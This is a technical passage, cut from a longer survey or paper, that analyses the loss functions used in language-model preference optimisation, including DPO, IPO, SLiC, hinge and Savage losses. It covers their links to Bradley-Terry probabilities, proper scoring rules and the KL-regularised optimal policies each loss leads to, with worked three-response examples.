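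The sign can be correct even when both responses become rarer. If training takes them to 0.8% and 4%, the odds have doubled, but more than six percentage points of probability have gone to other responses. Those may be better than both or worse than both, and the sign of this margin doesn't show which. Wills and colleagues therefore do not treat contextual preference accuracy as a measure of the quality of generated text. A model could score perfectly on it by shifting every pair's odds slightly in the right direction, while its output stayed almost indistinguishable from the reference policy's.

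## Which losses recover Bradley-Terry probabilities as well as the sign?

All six losses give the right sign when each pair's margin can take any value, but the margins differ in size. If 75% of annotators prefer a response, the best margin is 1.10 for the logistic loss, 0.50 for the squared loss and 1 for the hinge loss. The logistic and squared margins change with the preference probability, so a developer can calculate the 75% from either. The hinge margin would also be 1 if only 55% preferred the response.

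### Reading a probability off a margin

Suppose $\varphi$ is differentiable. At a margin that minimises the conditional risk, the slope of the risk is zero:

$$C_\eta'(u) = \eta\,\varphi'(u) - (1-\eta)\,\varphi'(-u) = 0.$$

Solving for $\eta$ instead of $u$ gives

$$\eta = G(u) = \frac{\varphi'(-u)}{\varphi'(u)+\varphi'(-u)}.$$

$G$ is the link of the loss, and inverting it gives the minimising margin.

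For the logistic loss, the two slopes are $\varphi'(u) = -\sigma(-u)$ and $\varphi'(-u) = -\sigma(u)$, which sum to $-1$, so the link is $\sigma(u)$ and the minimising margin is the log-odds. For the exponential loss, the slopes are $-e^{-u}$ and $-e^{u}$, so the link is $e^u/(e^u+e^{-u}) = \sigma(2u)$ and the margin is half the log-odds. For the squared loss, the slopes are $2(u-1)$ and $-2(u+1)$, which sum to $-4$, so the link is $(1+u)/2$ and the margin is $2\eta-1$. The truncated squared loss has the same minimiser. For the Savage loss, the slopes are $-2\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)^2$ and $-2\sigma(u)^2\sigma(-u)$. Their common factor cancels, so the link is again $\sigma(u)$.

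| Loss | Link $G(u)$ | Margin at $\eta=0.55$ | at $\eta=0.75$ | at $\eta=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\sigma(u)$ | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Savage | $\sigma(u)$ | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| Exponential | $\sigma(2u)$ | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.47 |
| Squared | $(1+u)/2$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Truncated squared | $(1+u)/2$, limited to $[0,1]$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Hinge | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A zero slope does not guarantee a minimum unless the loss is convex. The negative of the logistic loss, $-\log(1+e^{-u})$, has the same $G$ as the logistic loss because the minus signs cancel, but the log-odds maximises its expected value. Rewriting the slope of the risk gives a test that also works for nonconvex losses:

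$$C_\eta'(u) = -\big[\varphi'(u)+\varphi'(-u)\big]\,\big(G(u)-\eta\big).$$

If the loss decreases everywhere, the factor in front is positive. If $G$ is also strictly increasing, the risk falls until $G(u)$ reaches $\eta$ and then rises, so the stationary point is the only minimum. The Savage loss meets both conditions.

### What the hinge loss throws away

Both hinge slopes are $-1$ for margins between $-1$ and 1, so $G$ is one half throughout that range. For a pair with $\eta > 1/2$, the expected loss falls at the constant rate $2\eta-1$ until the margin reaches 1. Beyond 1, the majority labels have zero loss, but the minority labels make the expected loss rise at rate $1-\eta$. The expected loss is therefore smallest at a margin of 1, whether annotators split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1.

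The hinge loss differs from the squared loss as a median differs from a mean. If the label is 1 when the first response wins and 0 when it loses, and $q = (1+u)/2$, then for margins between $-1$ and 1 the squared loss is four times the squared difference between the label and $q$, and the hinge loss is twice the absolute difference. The mean of the labels, $\eta$, minimises the expected squared error. Their median minimises the expected absolute error, and it is 1 if most annotators prefer the first response and 0 if most prefer the second. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, point out the link between hinge loss and absolute error, and describe support vector machines as apparently the only common method that classifies without first estimating probabilities.

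Training a support vector machine with the hinge loss sacrifices knowledge of $\eta$ but can make the classifier faster. The classifier scores a new example by comparing it with stored training examples, called support vectors, so it runs faster when it has fewer of them. Bartlett and Tewari (2007) study this tradeoff in *Sparseness vs Estimating Conditional Probabilities*. With enough data and suitable regularization, the share of training examples that a hinge-loss machine keeps approaches the average of $2\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$. A machine trained with the truncated squared loss keeps every example whose label is at all uncertain. If every example had $\eta = 0.75$, the hinge-loss machine would store half the data, while the truncated squared loss would require storing all of it.

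Bartlett and Tewari also analyse losses between these two, including one that adds a third of the truncated squared loss to two thirds of the hinge loss. Its link is $(2+u)/4$ for margins between $-1$ and 1, so a user can recover any probability between 25% and 75%, but every more lopsided preference gets a margin of exactly 1 or $-1$. They prove that if a convex loss allows $\eta$ to be recovered throughout an interval around one half, it loses sparseness throughout that interval. The only way to regain sparseness is to shorten the interval, since giving up the probabilities in part of its interior doesn't help.

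A language model doesn't store its training pairs, and generating text takes the same compute however many of them influenced the weights. The saving therefore doesn't carry over to SLiC, although the loss of information does.

A loss without a kink at 1 can also fail to recover the probability. The sigmoid loss $1-\tanh(u)$ is smooth and gives the right sign, but its slope is the same at $u$ and $-u$, so $G$ is one half everywhere and $\eta$ cannot be recovered from the margin.

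### Proper losses and their links

The general theory of losses that recover probabilities grew partly out of work on judging forecasts. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $q$ of rain and pays a penalty $\ell_1(q)$ if it rains and $\ell_0(q)$ if it doesn't. The expected penalty, when the true probability is $\eta$, is

$$\eta\,\ell_1(q) + (1-\eta)\,\ell_0(q).$$

The penalty is a proper scoring rule if announcing $q = \eta$ always minimises the expected penalty, and strictly proper if no other announcement does as well. The log loss, with penalties $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$, is strictly proper. So is squared error, with penalties $(1-q)^2$ and $q^2$, which forecasters call the Brier score. Classification error is proper but not strictly so, because any $q$ on the same side of one half as $\eta$ does equally well. Buja and colleagues call a proper rule Fisher consistent, which is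 a stronger use of the term than Lin's, since Lin required only the correct side of one half.

A proper loss scores probabilities, but a margin can be any real number, so a link function is needed to relate the two. A proper loss combined with a link is called a proper composite loss, and *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) characterises which margin losses have this form. All six losses here have it except the hinge loss.

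IPO's loss and the Savage loss, which Tang and colleagues credit to a 2008 paper by Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, apply the same scoring rule through different links. Substituting $q = (1+u)/2$ into the Brier penalty $(1-q)^2$ gives $(1-u)^2/4$, a quarter of the squared loss. Substituting $q = \sigma(u)$ instead gives $1/(1+e^u)^2$, the Savage loss. The first link can give probabilities above 1, since a margin of 1.2 corresponds to a preference probability of 110%. Buja and colleagues make the same complaint about squared error in ordinary regression on 0-1 labels, and suggest a link such as the logistic as more meaningful.

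Scoring rules also differ in how heavily they penalize errors at different probabilities. The slope of the expected penalty in $q$ is always $\omega(q)(q-\eta)$ for some weight function $\omega$. Buja and colleagues show that this weight is $1/(q(1-q))$ for the log loss and proportional to $(q(1-q))^{-3/2}$ for the exponential loss. For squared error, it is constant. The log loss therefore penalizes an error of one percentage point near $q = 0.95$ about 5 times as heavily as the same error near $q = 0.5$, and the exponential loss about 12 times as heavily. Squared error penalizes the two equally, whether it uses IPO's link or Savage's.

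The weights make no difference when the model can set each pair's margin freely, because the best prediction is then exactly right on every pair. When the model cannot fit every pair, the weights determine which errors remain. Buja and colleagues consider the exponential loss's reliance on extreme probabilities a drawback. They suspect that boosting, which combines many weak classifiers and made this loss popular, succeeds "not because but in spite of its loss function".

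### The condition for a Bradley-Terry link

Bradley-Terry fixes the odds of a preference at $\eta/(1-\eta) = e^{\Delta r}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The first-order condition for the minimising margin fixes the same odds at $\varphi'(-u)/\varphi'(u)$. If the minimising margin is to equal the reward difference up to a constant scale, so that $\Delta r = cu$ for some $c>0$, the loss must satisfy

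$$\frac{\varphi'(-u)}{\varphi'(u)} = e^{cu} \quad \text{for every } u.$$

The logistic and Savage losses satisfy this with $c=1$, and the exponential loss with $c=2$. Mohri and Zhong (2026) use the logistic loss in *Mind the Gap* and describe it as standard. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds equal the reward difference, so the true reward minimises this loss.

For the squared loss, the ratio is $(1+u)/(1-u)$, which is not exponential in $u$. Near zero it is close to $e^{2u}$, so the squared and exponential losses give almost the same margin at $\eta = 0.55$. At $\eta = 0.95$, the margin is 0.90 for the squared loss and 1.47 for the exponential loss.

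The condition leaves a lot of freedom. It holds exactly when the slope of the loss can be written as

$$\varphi'(u) = -w(u)\,\sigma(-cu), \qquad w(u) = w(-u).$$

The factor $-\sigma(-cu)$ is the slope of the logistic loss, up to scale, so the slope of each of these losses is the logistic slope multiplied by a weight that depends on the size of the margin but not its sign. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) takes a statistical approach and reaches the same form, in which the derivatives of its consistent margin losses are log-likelihood scores multiplied by an even function. If $w$ is positive, the stationary point is a minimum even if the loss isn't convex, because the slope of the conditional risk, $w(u)(\sigma(cu)-\eta)$, is negative below the correct margin and positive above it.

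The weight $w$ is 1 for the logistic loss, $2\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$ for Savage and $e^u+e^{-u}$ for the exponential loss. The three losses have the same optimal margin up to scale, but their slopes differ widely on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. When it is wrong by a margin of 3, the slopes have sizes 0.95, 0.09 and 20 respectively.

The scale $c$ matters less for recovering probabilities than for training a policy. A developer who used the exponential loss could recover the probabilities by doubling every margin and applying the sigmoid, but the policy would still have been trained to half the Bradley-Terry margin.

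### Squared-loss margins do not add up

The squared loss recovers $\eta$ when the margin is a free function of both responses. It needs no Bradley-Terry assumption, because $2\eta-1$ minimises the expected loss on each pair whatever produced the preferences. Recovery can fail when these margins must be reduced to one score per response.

Take annotators who follow Bradley-Terry and prefer A to B and B to C by 70 to 30, and hence A to C by about 84 to 16. The log-odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.69, and the first two sum to the third. The margins for the squared loss are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.69, and the first two sum to 0.8. In general, if $s$ and $t$ are the squared-loss margins on two successive comparisons, Bradley-Terry makes the margin between the endpoints

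$$\frac{s+t}{1+st}.$$

When both preferences point the same way, the denominator is greater than 1, so the margin between the endpoints is smaller than the sum. Therefore, no scores for A, B and C can give all three margins their best values.

A score-difference model trained with the squared loss cannot fit all three pairs exactly. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, its best margins are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.73, which the link turns into 68%, 68% and 86%. The order is right, but the probabilities are off by about two percentage points. Tang and colleagues note that the optimal score of a response in this setting equals its average probability of beating other responses from the data, plus a constant. With the loss written as $(u-1)^2$, the average is also multiplied by 2. This average is a reasonable target, and IPO's designers wanted something like it, but it is not the Bradley-Terry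 reward.

Other populations would suit the squared loss better. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C by 70 to 30, but A to C by 90 to 10. The squared-loss margins are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, so the first two sum to the third, while the log-odds of 0.85, 0.85 and 2.20 do not add up this way. How the annotators' preferences combine therefore determines which loss fits a score-difference model without distortion.

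### Does the loss have to be convex, or even decreasing?

In *DPO Unchained*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine how much of DPO still holds without the Bradley-Terry model. They replace that model with one in which the preference probability is $F$ of a difference of two utilities, where $F$ can be any strictly increasing function with values between 0 and 1 that satisfies $F(z)+F(-z) \le 1$. If the sum is below 1, the remainder is the probability that an annotator declines to choose.

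They derive this model from axioms about human choice. Under the main axiom, if people prefer A to B at least as strongly as D to E, and B to C at least as strongly as E to F, they must prefer A to C at least as strongly as D to F. This is weaker than Bradley-Terry, in which the strengths of the preferences for A over B and B over C also determine exactly how strongly people prefer A to C.

For training, Zhou and colleagues replace DPO's log loss with the general class of proper losses studied by the statistician Leonard Savage. Their main theorem says that for any strictly increasing functions $\psi$ and $\tilde F$, the second with values between 0 and 1, a strictly proper loss exists with

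$$\psi(z) = \ell_0\big(\tilde F(z)\big).$$

The function $\psi(z)$ corresponds to $\varphi(-z)$ here, so under the theorem the margin loss must be strictly decreasing but need not be convex. This excludes IPO's squared loss, which rises for margins above 1. The paper concludes that any permitted loss works with any permitted choice model.

This last conclusion is consistent with the formula for $G$, which shows that a margin loss determines its own link, because a proper loss consists of two penalties and the theorem matches only one of them to $\psi$. For the exponential loss with a sigmoid link, the theorem gives a penalty of $e^u$ when the second response wins, and properness then forces the penalty when the first response wins to be $-u$, up to a constant. The expected loss $(1-\eta)e^u - \eta u$ has its minimum at the log-odds, as the sigmoid link requires.

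DPO-style training, however, applies one function to the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, so the penalties are $e^u$ and $e^{-u}$, and the minimum is at half the log-odds. For a pair with $\eta = 0.75$, applying the sigmoid to that margin gives 63% instead of 75%. To use the theorem's loss, a developer would have to order the two responses before labelling and apply a different function depending on which one won. The theorem shows that a proper loss exists for every combination, but not that the usual training procedure minimises it.

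Their experiment used a nonconvex variant of the exponential loss that equals $e^{-u}$ for margins $u$ above $\log(2/a)$ and flattens out below that, so that no pair can have a loss greater than $a$. This loss decreases strictly, as the theorem requires, but the ratio $\varphi'(-u)/\varphi'(u)$ stays at $a^2/4$ once $u$ passes $\log(a/2)$. With $a = 6$, the link therefore never rises above 90%. For pairs with 92% or 99% agreement, the expected loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows. Training on preferred and rejected responses recovers probabilities only if $G$ also keeps increasing.

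The experiment gives little evidence on whether nonconvexity helps. In what they call a toy experiment, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with each loss and had a Gemini model judge the answers to AlpacaEval 2, a set of test prompts. Averaged over two runs, the variant beat the exponential loss in 44.6% of comparisons with $a = 10$, 54.5% with $a = 6$ and 53.0% with $a = 3$. The variant with $a = 10$ is the closest of the three to the exponential loss, so its win rate should be the closest to 50%. It is instead the furthest away, which suggests that noise accounts for a good part of the differences.

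Although the squared loss is nonmonotone, its link recovers $\eta$ exactly when the margin is free. The best margin then always lies between $-1$ and 1, where the loss falls as the margin grows. The loss rises beyond 1, which matters when a model is pushed there, for example because its scores have to satisfy several comparisons at once. The model is then penalized for ranking a pair correctly by too large a margin. The truncated squared loss removes this penalty without changing the link between $-1$ and 1.

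### A preference model built from the loss

Mohri and Zhong connect losses to probabilities in another way. Given a convex loss $\Phi$, they define a preference model by

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \exp\big(-\Phi(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))\big),$$

so that $\Phi$ is the negative log-likelihood of a label. If preferences follow this model, they argue, minimising $\Phi$ gives the same policy as maximising the regularized reward. The argument would cover a whole family of losses at once.

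But one of the two responses has to win, so the probabilities of the two outcomes must sum to 1:

$$e^{-\Phi(u)} + e^{-\Phi(-u)} = 1 \quad \text{for every } u.$$

The logistic loss meets the condition because $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u) = 1$. At $u=0$, the condition requires $\Phi(0) = \log 2$, about 0.69. The hinge loss, the exponential loss and $(u-1)^2$ fail because they all equal 1 at $u=0$, which makes the two probabilities sum to $2/e$, about 0.74, instead of 1.

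The missing 26% can be read as annotators who decline to choose only if the probabilities of the two choices never sum to more than 1. At a margin of 1, they sum to 1.14 for the hinge loss and 1.02 for the squared loss. The sum never exceeds 1 for the exponential loss, but minimising that loss on the labels annotators do give still doesn't recover the reward. If the true reward difference is 1, the minimising margin is 1.18.

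Dividing both probabilities by their sum would make them add to one, but the negative log-likelihood would then be a different loss. For $(u-1)^2$, it becomes $\log(1+e^{-4u})$, the logistic loss applied to four times the margin.

Their theorem therefore applies to no population when $\Phi$ is the hinge, exponential or squared loss. It applies to at least one population whenever $\Phi = -\log F$ for a function $F$ that rises from 0 to 1 and satisfies $F(u)+F(-u) = 1$. The logistic loss is the best-known example. If a loss of this kind is smooth, its link is $F$.

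### When nobody knows the annotators' link

Two links are now in play. One belongs to the loss and turns the minimising margin into $\eta$. The other belongs to the annotators and turns a difference of rewards into $\eta$. Write $F$ for the annotators' link. With free margins, minimising the loss gives

$$u^* = G^{-1}\big(F(\Delta r)\big).$$

Passing $u^*$ through $G$ gives the right preference probability even if $F$ and $G$ differ. But the margin is proportional to the reward difference only if $F$ and $G$ are the same function up to a change of scale.

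A standard way to motivate $F$ is to suppose that an annotator perceives each response's reward with a random error and picks the response that seems better. Gumbel-distributed errors lead to Bradley-Terry, while normally distributed errors lead to Thurstone's model, in which $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution (the probit link). There is no obvious reason why human errors should follow one distribution rather than the other.

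The Bradley-Terry and probit models are hard to tell apart on close pairs. Suppose each of five responses beats the next with probability 70%. The first then beats the third with probability 84.5% under Bradley-Terry and 85.3% under probit, and beats the last with probability 96.7% under Bradley-Terry and 98.2% under probit. The log-odds for the last comparison are 3.4 under Bradley-Terry and 4.0 under probit, so if the probit model were true, a developer who used log-odds as rewards would exaggerate large reward differences relative to small ones.

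Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes that preferences depend on a difference of rewards through some increasing link function $F$, but leaves $F$ to be determined by the data. This seems too flexible, because if a set of margins fits the data, so does any increasing transformation of those margins, with $F$ adjusted to compensate.

Additivity removes most of this freedom. Suppose that a transformation $m$ turns one set of margins into another, and that both sets are differences of scores. For three responses, let $s$ be the margin of the first over the second and $t$ the margin of the second over the third. The margin of the first over the third is $s+t$, and the same must hold after the transformation, so

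$$m(s) + m(t) = m(s+t).$$

If the responses provide a rich enough range of margins, the only increasing functions that satisfy this condition are multiplications by a positive constant. Comparisons then determine the rewards up to scale and a constant for each prompt, even though the link is unspecified. The argument requires at least three responses to a prompt. A dataset with one pair per prompt contains no such triple, so the result depends on the wider population of comparisons and on how well the model generalises across prompts.

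Kallus turns this into three training methods. One estimates the link and the policy together by maximum likelihood, and another plugs in a separate estimate of a quantity related to the link. The third, a variant of DPO that works on pairs of pairs, needs no such estimate but can use the data less efficiently. None of them can recover the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by 2 and stretching $F$ to match leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. Kallus therefore sets a limit on how far the policy may diverge from the reference, instead of fixing $\beta$, and scales the learned rewards to meet it.

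## Which losses lead to the KL-regularized optimal policy?

When preferences follow Bradley-Terry with reward $r$, minimising the logistic or Savage loss gives exactly the RLHF policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$, given enough comparisons and a flexible enough model. The exponential loss gives the same policy after a correction to $\beta$, while the squared and hinge losses generally give a different one.

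### Optimal for some reward

$L(r)$ is the average of $\varphi\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$ over labelled pairs, and $L(\pi)$ is the same average when the reward is the implicit reward of $\pi$. The theorem by Tang and colleagues from the first section is that a policy that minimises $L(\pi)$ is the KL-regularized optimal policy for a reward that minimises $L(r)$. The minimum of $L(\pi)$ is over all policies with the same support as the reference policy.

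For the proof, let $r$ be any reward and let $\pi_r = \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)/Z$ be its KL-regularized optimal policy. The implicit reward of $\pi_r$ differs from $r$ only by a function of the prompt, so $L(\pi_r) = L(r)$. Conversely, every policy $\pi$ is KL-regularized optimal for its own implicit reward $r_\pi$, and $L(\pi) = L(r_\pi)$ by definition. Policies and rewards can therefore achieve the same loss values. If $\pi$ minimises the loss over policies, then $r_\pi$ minimises it over rewards, and $\pi$ is optimal for $r_\pi$.

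This proof does not depend on $\varphi$, so it holds even for the loss $e^{u}$, which penalizes a model for ranking pairs correctly. Under Bradley-Terry, the policy that minimises this loss is KL-regularized optimal for a reward that ranks every pair backwards.

The previous section gave the condition for a loss to recover the annotators' reward $r$ up to scale, which is $\varphi'(-u)/\varphi'(u) = e^{cu}$ for some $c > 0$. Under Bradley-Terry, such a loss recovers $r/c$, and training leads to the policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big(r/(c\beta)\big)/Z$. A developer who wants the RLHF policy for a given $\beta$ must therefore train with $\beta/c$.

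### Three responses and six losses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, and the reference policy produces them equally often. Annotators compare the three pairs equally often. They prefer a to b by odds of 2 to 1, b to c by 8 to 1, and a to c by 16 to 1, which fits Bradley-Terry exactly. The rewards are $\log 16$, $\log 8$ and 0, so with $\beta = 1$ the target policy produces a, b and c in the ratio 16 : 8 : 1.

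| Loss | Scores of a, b, c | Policy's probabilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, Savage | 2.77, 2.08, 0 | 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 |
| Exponential | 1.39, 1.04, 0 | 0.51, 0.36, 0.13 |
| Squared, truncated squared | 0.96, 0.70, 0 | 0.46, 0.36, 0.18 |
| Hinge | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |

All six losses rank responses in the same order as the rewards, but only the logistic and Savage losses recover the KL-regularized optimal policy without adjusting $\beta$. The exponential loss has $c = 2$, so its scores are half the rewards, and training with $\beta = 0.5$ recovers that policy exactly.

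If each margin could be chosen independently, the squared loss would give a margin of 0.33 for a over b, 0.78 for b over c and 0.88 for a over c. But margins are differences between scores, and the first two add up to 1.11, so no scores can produce all three. The scores that minimise the loss give margins of 0.26, 0.70 and 0.96. These all lie between $-1$ and 1, where the truncated squared loss equals the squared loss, so both losses lead to the same policy.

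The hinge loss would be lowest with a margin of 1 on every pair, which is also impossible. The best achievable margins are 1 for a over b, 1 for b over c and 2 for a over c. The last is larger than necessary, but annotators choose c over a only once in 17 comparisons, so the extra margin adds little loss. Reducing the margin between a and b to avoid it would add more loss.

No value of $\beta$ turns the squared-loss policy into the target. Changing $\beta$ multiplies every log-ratio by the same factor, so it can't change the ratio of the gaps between successive scores, which is 1 to 2.7 for the squared loss and 1 to 3 for the target. But with $\beta = 0.35$ the squared loss gives 0.65, 0.31 and 0.04, which would be hard to distinguish from the target by sampling. The hinge loss does worse. Its two gaps are equal, so for every $\beta$ the odds of a against b are the same as the odds of b against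 c, and lowering $\beta$ until c falls to 0.04 raises a to 0.78.

When preferences are mild, all the smooth losses come close to one another after such a correction. Tang and colleagues expand each loss around a margin of zero and keep the terms up to $u^2$. What remains is the squared loss with $\beta$ replaced by

$$\beta' = \frac{\varphi''(0)}{|\varphi'(0)|}\,\beta.$$

The factor is 1 for the exponential loss and $1/2$ for the logistic and Savage losses, so DPO with $\beta = 1$ behaves roughly like IPO with $\beta = 0.5$ when margins are small. The preferences in the example are stronger, which is why IPO had to use $\beta = 0.35$ to match DPO there. The hinge loss is linear around zero, so it has no matching IPO $\beta$.

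The squared-loss policy also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If they never compared a with c, the squared loss could fit both remaining margins exactly, and the policy's probabilities would become 0.49, 0.35 and 0.16. The logistic policy would stay the same, because the true rewards already give each pair the margin that minimises its expected logistic loss.

### The policy that IPO aims at

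The squared loss misses the RLHF policy because IPO's designers wanted a different one. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues start from a family of objectives,

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi(\eta(x,y,y'))\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison and $\Psi$ is a nondecreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the average over $y'$ equals $r(x,y)$ minus a constant, and the objective is the same as RLHF's. They object that log-odds reward tiny improvements on preferences that are already lopsided. Raising a preference probability from 50% to 73% adds 1 to the log-odds, but so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%.

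IPO sets $\Psi(\eta) = \eta$ instead. Let $w(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from $\mu$. IPO then maximises the average of $w$ minus the KL penalty, and the solution is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(w/\tau)/Z$. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the same formula. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the case $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ as ordinary RLHF in which the reward is the probability of beating the reference policy.

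It remains to show that the squared loss finds this policy. Fix a prompt, draw $y$ and $y'$ independently from $\mu$, and let $s(y)$ be the implicit reward of $y$. The expected loss on the pair is

$$1 - 2(2\eta-1)\big(s(y)-s(y')\big) + \big(s(y)-s(y')\big)^2.$$

Now average over pairs. The last term becomes twice the variance of $s$ under $\mu$. In the middle term, swapping $y$ and $y'$ changes the sign of both factors, so the two scores contribute equally and the average is $-4\,\mathbb{E}[(2w(y)-1)\,s(y)]$. Since $\mu$ beats itself half the time, $2w-1$ has mean zero, and this is $-4$ times the covariance of $2w$ and $s$. Completing the square gives

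$$L = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(2w) + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(s-2w).$$

Only the last term depends on the policy. It is zero exactly when $s(y) = 2w(y)$ plus a constant for every response that $\mu$ can produce. The minimising policy is therefore $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(2w/\beta)/Z$, the exact solution of IPO's objective with $\tau = \beta/2$. This result does not rely on a Bradley-Terry assumption. In the three-response example with uniform $\mu$, the win probabilities are 0.70, 0.57 and 0.22. Doubling the exact differences between them gives the margins of 0.26 and 0.70 found above.

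The argument requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same distribution. If one response comes from a strong model and the other from a weak one, the squared loss still has a minimiser, but its scores are generally not twice the win probabilities.

IPO's target also depends on the sampling distribution $\mu$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes the optimal policy as a function of the preferences, $\mu$ and the reference policy. If $\mu$ produces c 80% of the time and a and b 10% each, IPO's policy in the example is 1.16 times as likely to produce a as b. If the 80% goes to a instead, the ratio is 1.36. The ratio is lower in the first case because a and b both nearly always beat c, so comparisons with c do little to distinguish a from b. The DPO policy has a ratio of 2 in both cases.

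### When every annotator agrees

IPO and DPO differ most on unanimous preferences. At $\eta = 1$ the conditional risk is $\varphi(u)$, and the logistic (DPO), exponential and Savage losses keep falling as the margin grows. The policy's odds grow as $e^{u/\beta}$, so minimising these losses drives the rejected response's probability to zero for any $\beta$. The squared loss (IPO) is smallest at a margin of 1, which multiplies the reference odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. With two responses, a uniform reference and $\beta = 1$, the IPO policy produces the better response 73% of the time.

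DPO still matches the KL-regularized objective when preferences are unanimous. Under the Bradley-Terry model, unanimity implies an infinite difference in rewards, which no finite $\beta$ can offset, so RLHF with the exact reward would also give the rejected response zero probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF avoids this in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model. A dataset can easily look unanimous when the population isn't. If 80% of annotators prefer a response, three independent labels will all favour it about half the time.

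Tang and colleagues trained policies on three responses where the first always beats the other two and the second always beats the third, with $\beta = 1$. With the logistic, exponential and Savage losses, the policy converged to always producing the first response. With the squared, hinge and truncated squared losses, it stayed closer to the uniform reference policy. The formula for the squared loss's minimiser predicts this, giving probabilities of 0.56, 0.29 and 0.15. The hinge and truncated squared losses don't guarantee it, because both are zero whenever every margin is at least 1, so a policy that almost always produces the first response can also minimise them. Training doesn't reach such a policy only because the gradient vanishes once the margins reach 1.

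Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, IPO training can't change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, however bad one of them is. Suppose annotators in the earlier example never chose c. RLHF would remove it entirely, but IPO with $\beta = 1$ would still produce it 15% of the time. A lower $\beta$ would reduce that share but would also weaken regularization on every other pair.

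### When the order is enough

These differences don't matter for some uses, such as drawing several responses from the reference policy, scoring each by its implicit reward and keeping the best. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the same response with the highest score, so the loss only has to be order-consistent, meaning that its scores rank the responses to a prompt correctly. All six losses rank them correctly in the three-response example. With four draws from the uniform reference, this procedure selects response a about 80% of the time, b 19% and c 1%, whichever loss produced the scores. By contrast, a single sample from the trained policy is response a with a probability between 46% and 67%, depending on the loss.

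The order of the scores does not determine which policy has the higher average score. A policy that always produces b has an average Bradley-Terry reward of 2.08, while one that produces a or c with equal probability has an average of 1.39, so the first policy is better. With the hinge scores, both averages are 1. The RLHF objective contains an average of this kind, so transforming the reward usually changes the optimal policy even if the transformation preserves the order.

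The win rate, the probability that a policy's response beats one from the reference policy, is also an average, because it depends on how often the policy produces each response. In the example with $\beta = 1$, it is 64% for the logistic loss, 63% for hinge, 59% for exponential and 57% for squared. The logistic loss has the highest win rate, although IPO's objective is the one that rewards wins directly. But the logistic policy is also much further from the reference, with a KL divergence of 0.32, against 0.07 for the squared-loss policy.

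Lowering $\beta$ to 0.35 for the squared loss raises its KL divergence to 0.32 as well, and its win rate to about 64%. When $\mu$ is the reference policy, no other policy at the same KL divergence has a higher win rate than IPO's, because IPO's policy maximises the win rate minus a multiple of the divergence. In this example, its win rate is less than 0.1 percentage points above DPO's. Differences between losses at a single $\beta$ can therefore be mostly due to how strongly each one regularizes.

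### Responses that nobody compares

A margin loss can lead to the RLHF policy only if the comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through other responses. As the first section showed, the loss doesn't constrain a response that never appears in the data, but appearing in the data isn't enough. If annotators compare a with b and c with d, but never compare across the pairs, the loss determines the ratio of probabilities within each pair but not how much probability each pair gets in total. The policy could produce a or b 99% of the time or 1% of the time.

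Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the IPO loss has a unique minimiser if $\mu$ can produce every response that the reference policy can. Independent draws from such a $\mu$ can produce any pair of these responses, so the comparisons link all of them. But a dataset with one pair per prompt fixes only the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, and the probabilities of all other responses depend on how the network generalises.

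Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025), in *C2-DPO*, show from another direction how little the DPO loss determines. They replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with one that covers only the set $S$ of responses in the dataset:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\sum_{y\in S}\pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Let $\lambda$ be the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative to zero for a response in $S$ gives

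$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta + \lambda.$$

The last two terms are the same for every response in $S$, so they cancel when we subtract two rewards. The margin and the DPO loss are therefore the same as before, but the optimal policy is different. Outside $S$ there is no penalty, so any probability there goes to the responses with the highest reward, and $\lambda$ can't be smaller than that reward. If a response in $S$ has a reward no higher than the best response outside $S$, then $r(x,y) \le \lambda$, and its probability is at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference value. This applies to preferred responses as well as rejected ones.

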